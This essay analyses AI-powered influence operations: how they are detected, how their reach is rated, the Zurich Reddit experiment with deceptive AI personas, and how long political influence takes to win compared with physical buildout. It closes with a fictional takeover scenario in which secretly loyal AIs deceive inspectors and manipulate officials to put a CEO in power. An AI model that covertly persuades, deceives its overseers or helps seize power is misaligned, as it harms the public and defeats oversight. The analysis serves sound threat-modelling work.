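People can detect a forgery quickly but take months to learn who was behind it. In March 2026, fact-checkers in Ecuador debunked a TikTok video claiming that the government was secretly recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May, during protests in Bolivia, a fake recording of a water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government denied it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI publicly linked both to a group in Russia only on 8 October, but named no government agency.

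### What gives an operation away

Fake accounts are easiest to spot as a group. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes X accounts complaining that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. Any one of them could have belonged to a real person. But accounts from this group and a related one quoted the same post by a stranger within a few hours, and the accounts that quoted it were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. Investigators also look for shared infrastructure, such as one server hosting several supposedly unrelated websites.

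AI companies have another source of evidence, because operators use chatbots for office work as well as propaganda. The Russians in the Latin American case mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports discussed wages and hiring at a supposedly independent research centre, which suggested that the Russians ran it, apparently without the knowledge of its staff in Latin America. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that nobody had attributed these campaigns to Russia before.

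AI removes two older clues to propaganda, copied text and clumsy language. In *Generative propaganda*, Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet. The site mostly copied articles from elsewhere until September 2023, when its operators began using a language model to rewrite them. Daily output rose about 2.4-fold, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive and credible as the old ones. After the change, searching for duplicate text would have been much less effective, although some articles still contained the operators' instructions to the model.

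Operators who use AI for only part of their work can still leave clues such as copied text and language mistakes in the rest. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community whose promoters told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. But 34 of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website were copies. Another article called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. More use of AI could have removed both clues, but OpenAI found the wider operation only because its operators had used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site.

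An actor that runs its own model has no outside supplier watching its logs. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, suggests that operators may prefer open models on their own computers for this reason, even if those models are less capable. Some Chinese operators already use them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead. The reports described a much larger effort that OpenAI might otherwise never have learned of, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models.

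Most operators of influence campaigns have to choose between secrecy and the best model, because the model's supplier can monitor how they use it. The company with the AI lead is its own supplier, so it can have both. Its employees could still expose it, and so could the social media platforms where its accounts post.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026 by Nick Bostrom, David Rand and others, argues that coordination will also become harder to spot. It describes networks of AI personas that remember past conversations, vary their wording and timing, and learn which messages work. Such a network could make a fringe opinion look popular without posting the same sentence twice. The article is a forecast, and it proposes monitoring platforms for statistically unlikely coordination. To fake a consensus, a network must at least push many accounts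 in the same direction, and investigators can look for that pattern.

### The Breakout Scale and the published record

OpenAI rates influence operations on a scale that the investigator Ben Nimmo devised before joining the company. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* defines the scale's six categories by how far an operation spreads.

| Category | What the operation achieves | OpenAI's example |
|---|---|---|
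| 1 | Stays in one community on one platform | Chinese accounts attacking US tariffs and OpenAI, June 2026 |
| 2 | Reaches several platforms or several communities, but not both | "Stop News", a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain |
| 3 | Reaches several communities on several platforms | International Burke Institute (at the low end) |
| 4 | Gets mainstream media to amplify it | Iranian fake journalists, October 2026 |
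| 5 | Gets celebrities, politicians or other prominent people to amplify it | Russian operation in Latin America, October 2026 |
| 6 | Triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None so far |

Most of the operations that OpenAI has exposed rated 1 or 2. Tadepalli calls them "hilariously" ineffective, noting that none of the five in the company's first report, in 2024, rated above 2. They received little genuine engagement, and some of it came from users pointing out that the posts were fake, according to Michigan Public (2024). But Tadepalli's article, published in November 2026, does not mention the ratings of 4 and 5 from the month before.

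Those two ratings are weaker evidence of AI persuasion than they look. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium outlets, but Johnson reports that many drew few comments or reactions. In the Russian case, much of what the research centre published was original research by its human employees, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operation's high rating also seems to rest partly on fact-checks and official denials, so people who debunked a forgery may have raised the score.

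AI-written text does not seem to determine how far an operation spreads. In its February report, OpenAI found that some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. This difference was probably due mostly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

Ratings can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the operation's rating from Category 3 to Category 2. The original rating had relied on apparent partnerships with British websites, but other researchers showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add content without the owners' knowledge. The operators carried on after OpenAI exposed Stop News in October 2024.

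Even a correct rating measures an operation's spread, not its influence. Brookings presents this as an advantage, since analysts can use the scale without measuring changes in people's behaviour. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that only a change in behaviour, compared with what would have happened otherwise, shows whether an operation worked. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* adds that the scale suits operations that try to go viral, but not those that can succeed without wide exposure. An AI that privately persuaded three undecided legislators would barely register on the scale unless somebody traced their votes back to the AI.

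### The operations that nobody detected

Every published rating describes an operation that somebody caught. Suppose 80 of 100 operations are clumsy and 20 are skilled, and that investigators detect half of the clumsy ones but only 5% of the skilled ones. They will find 40 clumsy operations and one skilled one, so skilled operations will make up about 2% of detected operations, although they are 20% of all operations.

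An operation that changed the minds of millions of voters would have to reach many more, and some of them would probably notice. The record is therefore reasonable evidence that mass campaigns on social media have mostly failed, but it is much weaker evidence about whether private persuasion of officials has failed.

AI companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic warns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its cases are the most notable it has found, not typical misuse. Nine of them are influence operations, from places including Russia, Iran, Turkey and the Persian Gulf, according to the radio station WDBO. One group created hundreds of accounts that seemed to belong to ordinary people and used them to promote the same political view for a week. DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such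 campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether they change public opinion. None of the operations described here belonged to a company that builds leading AI, though such a company could hide its use of a model most easily.

Leaked documents can reveal operations that investigators miss. In August 2025 Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, about a system that profiles people from their online activity and generates messages tailored to them. GoLaxy had profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents point to earlier work in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but do not show that GoLaxy ran a campaign in the United States. The company denied the allegations. The documents are good evidence of interest in targeting elites but weak evidence of success, since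 companies often exaggerate what their products can do.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

The best-documented covert use of persuasive AI became known because the people behind it admitted to it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where AI ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) explain in *How Far Did They Go?* that the system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, had a language model choose the best, and published it after a random delay. Some replies also used guesses about the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on that person's earlier posts.

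The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. The AI had posted 1,532 comments, or about one every three days per account. That rate alone would hardly have made anyone suspicious.

Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI accounts claimed an identity of their own in 43% of comments, and some posed as professionals or as survivors of trauma. The accounts appealed to personal experience in 65% of comments and to outside sources in 75%, and disagreed with or corrected the other person in 93%. People on the forum usually cite authority much less often. This combination might have helped moderators detect the accounts as a group, even though each comment looked plausible.

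However, the comparison with people comes from earlier studies of the forum, not from the same discussions. A language model did the coding, although two people checked a sample of its hardest judgements. The analysis does not show which tactics changed anyone's mind, so the invented life stories may have done little to persuade people, though they did make the episode more offensive to the people who were deceived.

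### What knowing does to persuasion

Telling people they are talking to an AI does little to protect them. In the July 2026 experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, an unlabelled chatbot moved British participants by 12.6 points on a 0–100 scale, and a chatbot with a prominent AI label moved them by 13.1 points. Almost everyone in both groups already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them little new information. Labels might matter more on social media, where people often cannot tell whether they are talking to an AI.

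A third group, which saw the same label and the chatbot's purpose and instructions, moved by only 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

Participants saw that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its purpose. Some may therefore have been reacting to the attempted deception, and an honest campaign might lose less by being open. The experiment cannot separate reactions to the deception from reactions to the purpose itself.

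Even a general warning makes AI less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans to test a warning that developers or users can instruct AI systems to persuade, and that the systems' answers may be selective. Across both experiments, warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Adding which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference. The warnings did not noticeably reduce people's general trust in AI.

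Measured in points, the reductions were modest: about 1.8 in the first experiment and 3.2 to 3.5 in the second. Participants read the warning just before the conversation, and its effect may wear off once people have seen it many times. But unlike exposing an operation, a general warning can protect people from a campaign nobody has detected. Warning people also fits the theory of rational persuasion, in which listeners are most vulnerable when they do not realise that a source is choosing evidence that suits its aims.

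### How voters react to foreign interference

Voters who know that a foreign power is interfering in an election split along party lines instead of uniting against it. In survey experiments on Americans, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (*Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, 2020) found that respondents were more likely to condemn interference, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation when the interference helped the other party than when it helped their own. Even mild interference divided them this way. Respondents generally rejected military retaliation, even when their own party was the target.

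A foreign actor that helps one side can expect that side's supporters to be relatively forgiving. If that side wins, it will also control the government's response. The evidence that supporters are forgiving comes from reactions to hypothetical cases, though, and real voters would hear politicians argue over whether the interference had happened.

Dov Levin (2016), in *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, studied American and Soviet or Russian interventions in other countries' elections between 1946 and 2000. On average, an intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about three percentage points, and open interventions raised it more than covert ones.

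This does not prove that secrecy reduces influence. Levin argues that foreign powers usually intervene openly only when their local allies expect voters to accept it, so the open cases were already more promising. Many open interventions also relied on more than persuasion. Before Italy's 1948 election, for example, the United States warned that it would stop aid if the Communists won. An AI company without comparable aid to offer should not expect the same results.

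Open interference can also fail badly. Two weeks before Argentina's presidential election in February 1946, the US government published a report accusing Juan Perón of collaborating with the Nazis. Perón turned the campaign into a choice between himself and the American diplomat Spruille Braden, and won.

In Romania, suspected covert interference led to the reversal of a candidate's surprise success. Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. Intelligence documents published on 4 December described paid influencers and about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become highly active shortly before the vote. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, and the authorities later barred Georgescu from the rerun.

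Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election before anyone had publicly proved who was responsible for the campaign promoting Călin Georgescu. Declassified intelligence documents compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere, but Romanian journalists later reported that a domestic party, the National Liberals, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that helped him. A government can evidently cancel an operation's gains without establishing who ran it, but it then risks punishing the wrong people.

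Voters showed little sign of a backlash against the nationalists. Georgescu and another nationalist, George Simion, had together won about 37% in the annulled first round. In the May 2025 rerun, Simion alone won 41% in the first round, then lost the run-off with 46%. The list of candidates had changed, so the two elections are not strictly comparable, and anger at the annulment may have helped Simion. The case is also poor evidence about persuasive AI, because the documents mainly described coordinated accounts and paid promotion. If the campaign caused the annulment, it would reach Category 6 on the Breakout Scale even though it failed to put its candidate in office.

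### Whether open persuasion avoids the problem

The risk of exposure should deter some actors far more than others. Suppose an operation gains G if it stays hidden and costs L if someone exposes it. If q is the chance of exposure, the operation is worth running only if:

q < G/(G + L)

A contractor that would gain $10 million if undetected, and lose $1 million worth of fake accounts if exposed, can expect to profit unless the chance of exposure is above 91%. For an AI company that would gain the same amount but could lose $200 million in business, the threshold is about 5%. This may be one reason why published cases include so many cheap, disposable operations. A capability lead makes the risk of losing business less of a deterrent if angry customers have no equally good product to switch to.

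An actor that persuades openly has no hidden sponsor for anyone to expose. In the July experiment, an openly persuasive chatbot still moved people by 6.3 points, close to the 6.9 points that professional canvassers achieved in the study of expert persuaders, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different policies. In real life people can decline to talk, as most recipients of campaign chatbots' texts do. Governments can restrict an open campaign, and opponents can answer it. Openness also does not guarantee goodwill. Serbian radio did not hide where it came from, and it made Croatian listeners more hostile.

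The known leader in AI might prefer to put its name on an assistant but hide that it had told the assistant to favour a particular policy. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but this kind of disclosure made no detectable difference in the experiment. EU rules on political advertising go further by requiring advertisers to name their sponsors, but they do not cover chatbots. A law requiring companies to disclose their chatbots' instructions would probably protect users better, but only if outsiders could verify the disclosure.

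## How fast political influence can be won compared with physical buildout

A campaign that nobody exposes can still be too slow if physical buildout would have brought the same influence sooner or rivals catch up first.

### How long buildout takes

The engineering company Exyte estimates that building a chip factory takes 38 months in the United States, 34 in Europe and 19 in Taiwan, where builders get permits sooner and work round the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took nearly five years to build its first Arizona factory, but it plans to build later ones there in about two, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*.

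The research institute Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centres using satellite images and permits. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that these data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The fastest, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, aimed to reach one gigawatt in 12 months (Quartz, 2026).

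Electricity is often the slowest part. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18–24 months for the shell of an American data centre but an average wait of four years for power. Building a power plant does not necessarily shorten the wait. A gas plant takes two or three years once its turbines are available, and the two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about ten.

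Weapons take longest, although cheap drones can reach the battlefield far sooner than a new submarine. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that major programmes now need over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) quotes this figure, but it is the total development time, not a delay as the headline suggests. The Pentagon also has a faster route meant to take five years, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programmes entered it with unready technologies.

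### How long political change takes

Political change can take from a day to several years. In April 1974 army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in less than a day, after about seven months of organising. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened police surveillance powers, within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks, whereas the EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act. The two German states negotiated and approved their unification treaty in about 11 weeks in 1990. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took nearly two years to take effect after talks began in 2009.

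| Project or event | Time | Source or case |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | 19–38 months | Tom's Hardware |
| One-gigawatt data centre | 1–3.6 years | GlobeSt |
| Power for an American data centre | 4 years on average | Lovely |
| Power plant | 2–3 years (gas) to about 10 (nuclear) | Vogtle, for nuclear |
| Major American weapons programme | Over 12 years on average | Army Times, quoting GAO |
| Coup | Less than a day, after months of planning | Portugal, 1974 |
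| Cascade of protest | 4 days to 9 weeks | Russia, 1917; East Germany, 1989 |
| Election | 6 weeks after an early call, or up to 4 years on a fixed cycle | Britain, 2024; US presidency |
| Major law | 45 days to over 3 years | Patriot Act; EU AI Act |
| Treaty | 11 weeks to nearly 2 years | German unification; New START |

This comparison makes political influence look faster to win than it is, because most of the physical figures describe typical projects, while the political ones come from attempts that succeeded. About half of all coup attempts since 1950 have failed, and most protests don't remove anyone from power. If an attempt to pass a law takes three months and succeeds one time in ten, an actor who makes one attempt after another will need 30 months on average, longer than it takes to build a chip factory in Taiwan.

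The fastest cases also relied on things an AI company would not have. Portugal's plotters commanded troops, and the Patriot Act followed an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people.

### Why a calm country can change suddenly

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains sudden revolutions by people's habit of hiding what they think. Someone who dislikes the government may still support it in public, because open opposition is dangerous while few others dare to join. In Kuran's model, a person sides openly with the opposition if:

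F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

S is the share of people a person expects to oppose the government. F is the social reward for joining the opposition, and f is the reward for supporting the government. Each grows with the number of people on that side. N is the satisfaction of being honest about one's views, and x runs from 0 for someone who privately prefers the government to 1 for someone who privately prefers the opposition. As S rises, opposing the government becomes more attractive and supporting it becomes less so. Each person therefore has a threshold, the value of S at which they will join the opposition.

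Suppose ten people are deciding whether to protest. Two of them will protest if at least one other person does. The other eight need 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others, respectively. Nobody will go first, so there is no protest. Then one of the first two becomes willing to protest alone, and the other joins. With two people protesting, the person who needed two others joins, then the person who needed three, and so on until all ten are protesting.

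The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, so a survey would hardly have detected the change. The result is also fragile. If the person who needed four others had needed five, the protest would have stopped at four people.

In this example, whom a persuader reaches matters much more than how many. If an AI had lowered the thresholds of the five most cautious people by one each, there would still have been no protest. A false rumour that one person was already protesting would have brought out two people, and then everyone else. Fake accounts could in principle start such a rumour, but a government can use the same method to make opposition look smaller than it is.

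Kuran also gives more weight to a lieutenant stationed in the capital than to a peasant in a remote region. A cascade among a few thousand soldiers can therefore matter more than one among millions of farmers.

Centola and colleagues (2018) produced a similar tipping point in the laboratory. After groups of volunteers had settled on a shared name for a pictured face, a committed minority of about a quarter could make the whole group switch. This supports the general mechanism, but the experiment did not test whether people would switch if they risked prison by doing so.

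### Russia in 1917 and East Germany in 1989

The Russian monarchy fell after several crowds happened to meet. On 23 February 1917, by the Russian calendar of the time, people in Petrograd were queuing for food because of rumours of a shortage. A large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for entertainment, and women were leaving their factories to march for Women's Day. The capital's usual regiments were at the front, and the units of recruits that replaced them disintegrated when they met the crowds. By Kuran's account, the dynasty was finished within four days, although the Tsar formally abdicated a few days later.

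Hardly anyone expected the revolution. Kuran recounts that Lenin, in a talk in Switzerland early that year, predicted that people his age would not live to see it. Three days before the dynasty fell, the British ambassador reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious". Neither man was mistaken because he was ignorant of Russian politics.

East Germany's protest cascade took about nine weeks. Around 1,200 people gathered at a church in Leipzig on 4 September 1989, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* Three weeks later, some 5,000 marched and the surprised police did not intervene, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989*. About 70,000 marched on 9 October, and the government opened the Berlin Wall on 9 November.

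*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* interprets Leipzig's 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 as a way for people to learn how bad the regime was. Once that information was public, the regime could not survive, and the demonstrations gradually faded because they had little left to reveal. But the protesters also needed Soviet troops to stay in their barracks. Soviet tanks had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, and better persuasion in Leipzig could not have determined whether Moscow would use force again in 1989.

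### Whether anyone could start a cascade on purpose

According to *The Logic of Revolutions*, revolutions are typically unforeseeable because the thresholds that decide whether a protest spreads are hard to observe. This also makes revolutions hard to start. *Regime change and revolutionary entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a small revolutionary group that uses violence to convince people that many others oppose the government. A revolution may follow in one equilibrium of the model but never occurs in another. Kuran likewise argues that a whole generation of talented revolutionary leaders can fail if the conditions are wrong.

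An AI company might know more than those leaders did. Kuran notes that an ordinary citizen could in principle discover hidden discontent by polling people privately, but lacks the money and has little reason to do it. The owner of a popular chatbot could look for it in millions of private conversations. This seems to be the best argument that AI could make cascades easier to cause. However, a government could search its citizens' messages too, and people who expected someone to read their conversations would also hide their views from the chatbot.

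Starting a cascade also does not determine who benefits from it. Lenin's Bolsheviks took power eight months after the Petrograd crowds gathered, and Germany gained from an upheaval it had not caused. In April 1917 Germany let Lenin cross its territory on his way home from Switzerland. In March 1918 his government signed a treaty that gave up a vast area of the old Russian empire. But the German army was advancing when the Bolsheviks signed, and Germany lost these gains when it was defeated that November.

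### What AI can speed up

AI can research every legislator, draft a bill with its amendments, and hold hundreds of conversations at once, but it cannot bring forward a fixed election, shorten a legal waiting period, or build in a week the trust a minister would develop over two years of reliable advice.

Suppose a law needs two months of research and drafting, four months of persuasion, and six months of consultation, hearings and votes. An AI that made the research, drafting and persuasion ten times faster would cut the total from 12 months to 6.6, and one that made them a hundred times faster would cut it to 6.06. The difference is only about 16 days, so a large capability lead might produce only a small lead in time. The capability lead would matter more if the weaker AI could not win the votes at all.

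A crisis can shorten the fixed steps, as it did for the Patriot Act. An actor with capable AI could prepare bills and lists of sympathetic legislators for dozens of countries, then use them in a crisis. It could also build trust early. If a company's assistant has served a ministry well for two years, the company can use that trust as soon as it gains a lead, though the whole route will have taken more than two years.

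AI could also speed up buildout. Exyte's figure of 38 months for building an American chip factory includes 14 months before construction starts, mostly for permits and design. If AI eliminated those 14 months, the factory would still take 24. Winning political influence may therefore still be faster than physical buildout, but by a smaller margin.

### How long a lead lasts

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly indicates how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months on its general capability index since January. The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier,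 analysis finds* (2026).

These figures may understate the gap, because developers can tune their models to do well on published tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. A company may also have an unreleased model that is better than anything the researchers could test. But another leading company may be much closer behind than any open-weight model. None of the estimates covers persuasion or bargaining, where small models trained for the task have already caught up with some larger ones.

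A six-month lead will usually end before a given country holds an election. If a country votes every four years on a fixed date, the chance that an election falls within those six months is one in eight. Among 20 such countries, two or three would probably vote in that time. Such a lead is therefore more useful to an actor that can choose among many countries than to one that needs to influence a specific government.

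The actor also has to turn its influence into something lasting before the lead ends, because the effect of a single conversation will mostly have faded by then. An elected ally keeps office until the end of the term, even if voters regret their choice. A law stays in force until a majority repeals it, and a five-year contract lasts ten times as long as a six-month lead.

Hitler made his position permanent unusually quickly. Fifty-two days after he became chancellor, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let his cabinet make laws without parliament, so he no longer needed to keep winning votes. But he did not achieve this through persuasion alone. The police had already arrested many of his opponents, and Nazi paramilitaries filled the building during the vote.

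### A chief executive's rise to power by 2028

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story by Kastner published by AI Futures Project, describes a version of the fast route with dates. It assumes that one company has a commanding lead, that its AIs do what their makers intend, and that outsiders cannot reliably check what those intentions are.

| Date | Step | What must be true |
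|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | The chief executive secretly makes the company's AIs loyal to him | Nobody notices |
| Late 2027 | The government sets up an oversight committee, and the AI talks its members out of seeking more power for themselves | The members trust its advice |
| **Early 2028** | **The government hands rival projects' computing power to the company** | **The president believes that competition with China requires it** |
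| Late 2028 | The AI writes the chief executive's speeches and promotes favourable stories, and an ally wins the presidency | Social media companies let the AI run or write their ranking software |
| After the election | The chief executive becomes a presidential adviser and gradually replaces the others with loyal people | The president lets it happen |

The scenario depends most on the government's order in early 2028, which makes the company's temporary lead permanent. The company is only three to six months ahead, and the election is still most of a year away. Without the order, rivals could catch up before the vote and offer equally good advice to other candidates. The scenario also depends on the secret loyalty, but a company or state that openly directed its own AI would not need it.

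This step would also face opposition from many powerful people. In the story, suspicious rival chief executives demand that their own AIs inspect the company's system. The government agrees, but the system is capable enough to deceive the inspectors. If the company's lead were smaller, the inspection might expose the plan, and the rivals could use their own AI to lobby against the order.

In Kastner's story, a chief executive with AI that is superhuman at politics still needs 15 months to get from the secret change to an ally's election. Colossus 2's builders planned to reach a gigawatt in less time. By late 2028 the AI is also running robot factories and helping to design weapons, so the story does not show persuasion bringing power before physical buildout could. Kastner originally wrote a military coup, but decided that an AI able to defeat the army with robots could probably achieve the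 same result less crudely. That reasoning supports expecting a very capable AI to use persuasion, but it doesn't imply that persuasion would work years before force.

Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over. A commenter on the scenario's LessWrong page doubted that subtle manipulation could raise the odds of this more than about tenfold, for example from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The commenter had little confidence in this limit because it rested on a guess about how hard it is to shift political power by means such as manipulating social media.
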